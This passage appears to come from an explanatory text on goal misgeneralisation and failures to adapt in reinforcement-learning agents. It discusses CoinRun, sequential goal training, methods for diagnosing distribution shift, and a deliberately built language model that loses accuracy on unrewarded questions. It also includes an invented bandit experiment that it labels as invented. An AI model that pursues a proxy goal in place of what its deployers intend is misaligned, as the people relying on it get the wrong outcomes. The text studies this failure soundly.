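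Sometimes an agent's belief doesn't change. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents doing simulated household tasks ignored a new observation in their reasoning. Some of the agents had learned by reinforcement learning and others by imitation. The agents formed a strong but wrong belief as soon as they had acted, and the observation barely corrected it. Since the researchers selected cases in which agents ignored the observation, these results don't show how common the problem is.

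### An invented case

The following experiment and its results are invented. A network with memory trains on two-lever machines, with 100 pulls per episode. On 95% of the machines, lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and lever B with probability 0.4. On the other 5%, these probabilities are swapped. The experimenter then freezes the network and tests it on 200 swapped machines, where each win gives a reward of 10 instead of 1. The network's average falls from 68 wins per episode to 43, and in 170 of the 200 episodes it never pulls B in the second half.

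In 100 pulls on these machines, always pulling A would give 40 wins and always pulling B would give 70, so the best action has changed and a policy that still always pulls A would miss out on 30 wins. A specialist gets 70 wins, so as many wins are available as before. Thompson sampling, which starts with no preference for either lever, gets 65.

The training mix doesn't justify the network's failure to adapt either. Each zero from A doubles the odds that B is the better lever, and each win from A divides them by 1.75. On a swapped machine, a Bayesian learner that starts at 19 to 1 in favour of A would need about 17 pulls on average to favour B, and would lose about 5 wins as a result. Giving the network 500 pulls instead of 100 makes almost no difference.

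The experimenter then divides the payouts by ten, so that a win pays 1 as it did in training. Finally, the experimenter also starts each episode with a recorded history of 20 pulls of each lever, in which A won 8 times and B won 14 times. Given this history, a Bayesian learner with the training prior would be 99% sure that B is better.

| Version of the test | Episodes out of 200 in which the network never pulls B in the second half |
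|---|---|
| Original | 170 |
| Familiar payouts | 110 |
| Familiar payouts and recorded history | 96 |

The unfamiliar payouts explain 60 of the 170 failures, and a lack of evidence about B explains another 14. In the remaining 96, a probe of the network's memory favours B in 80 episodes and A in 16.

This network therefore fails to adapt on about half of the machines (48%, with a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 55%), mostly because it doesn't act on evidence that it has registered. The original result of 85% overstated the failure. Unlike the policy that never tries the risky arm, this network would have earned more in training by switching on the swapped machines, so its failure to switch isn't the best response to its training rewards. This result applies only to this one trained network.

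### Goal misgeneralisation

Some policies still act competently outside their training conditions but earn little reward, because they appear to pursue a goal that matched the reward only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

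A well-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

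In training, moving right earned the agent exactly as much reward as going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much less likely to ignore it. In another test, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it went straight through all 114 times it got there, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values.

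In the same game, a fixed habit can look like adaptation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun*, and it got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. But a policy that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5% of levels, because the coin was often in its path. On a scale where this habit scores 0 and getting every coin scores 1, the trained agent scores 0.08. Armstrong and colleagues think even this small advantage may come from avoiding enemies and obstacles. In one level, with the coin behind it, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. A better test would use only levels in which an agent that keeps moving right misses the coin.

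An agent can also keep an old goal after further training on a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Of these, 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on a second object for another 3 million. The researchers then put the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object they reached first. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between such pairs.

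After the second stage, agents still somewhat preferred features of the first goal, even when the second goal didn't share them. An agent may therefore learn to reach the newly rewarded object and still prefer objects that resemble the old one. A test with only the new goal present would not detect this.

### When the agent can't observe the new reward

The CoinRun agent had no way to discover its mistake. Its weights were frozen, its network had no memory, and running past the coin gave a reward of 0, like every other step. If the designers had wanted the agent to reach the right-hand end, the test levels would have looked identical, and going right would have been correct. No policy that sees only the screen can be right in both cases, so the information needed to distinguish them has to come from more varied training or from a person.

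Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method to produce two candidate reward functions from unlabelled images of the test levels, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates, without the person's choice, got it in 65.4%.

Peng and colleagues developed a more detailed procedure for finding what has shifted. The user watches a robot fail, then demonstrates once what it should have done. The system searches for the smallest change to the scene that would have made the robot act as in the demonstration. If the robot crashes while fetching a glass mug but would have succeeded with a ceramic one, the mug's material is the likely cause. The user then sees both versions and says whether the material matters for the task. If it doesn't, the system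 copies the demonstration with mugs of other materials and trains the robot on the copies. If it does, the user may want something different from what the robot learned to do, which would be a reward shift.

Twenty people tried this on two navigation tasks and a task with a simulated robot arm, and gave 240 responses. They identified the cause of a failure significantly more accurately when they also saw the edited version. When the task made a feature relevant, they correctly rejected the edited version 79% of the time. However, the researchers assigned the goals and supplied the demonstrations, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with their own. The method also needs a list of features that might matter and a way to edit them. The robots had learned from demonstrations instead of rewards.

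### When training selects a whole policy

Further training can also improve a policy on the tasks that give rewards while making it worse on others. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, for example, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The fine-tuned model behaved like each character about half the time.

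The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. On questions labelled B it fell from 40% to 0%, although the questions differed only in their label. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

Their simplified model of the training explains why. In this model, the log-odds of behaving like Alice rise by the formula given earlier for learning to choose between two actions, with whole policies in place of the actions. The formula includes only the reward each policy earns on the training questions, so training does nothing to preserve good behaviour on questions labelled B.

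In another version, each question was labeled with a year, and each of three characters answered questions up to a set year and refused later ones. Training on questions from 2025 and then from 2026 improved accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at 0%. A developer who measured only the latest training year would have seen two successful adaptations. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built these models to fail, so their results show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur in ordinary training.

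### Does goal misgeneralisation count as failure to adapt?

One view is that a CoinRun agent fails to adapt when it keeps a behavior that no longer earns reward. The people who deploy the agent want it to collect coins, the coins are in plain view, and the agent has the skill to reach them. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent could learn the intended task with a little further training, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failure.

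The other answer is that the agent had nothing to adapt to. The coin still gave a reward of 10, so the reward function hadn't changed, and the agent received no evidence that going right had stopped leading to reward. Judged by what it could have learned from its observations, the CoinRun agent didn't fail to adapt, but was trained in a way that didn't distinguish getting the coin from going right. This answer seems better because it suggests the right remedy. A few randomly placed coins in training help a great deal, while training the agent to respond faster to changes in reward wouldn't help in CoinRun.

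Goal misgeneralisation can also occur when the agent observes its rewards. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. This looks like a failure to adapt, because the agent's observations included its past rewards, which were evidence that it should stop following the partner. One proposed remedy is to train the agent with a wider range of partners, so that it learns when not to follow one.
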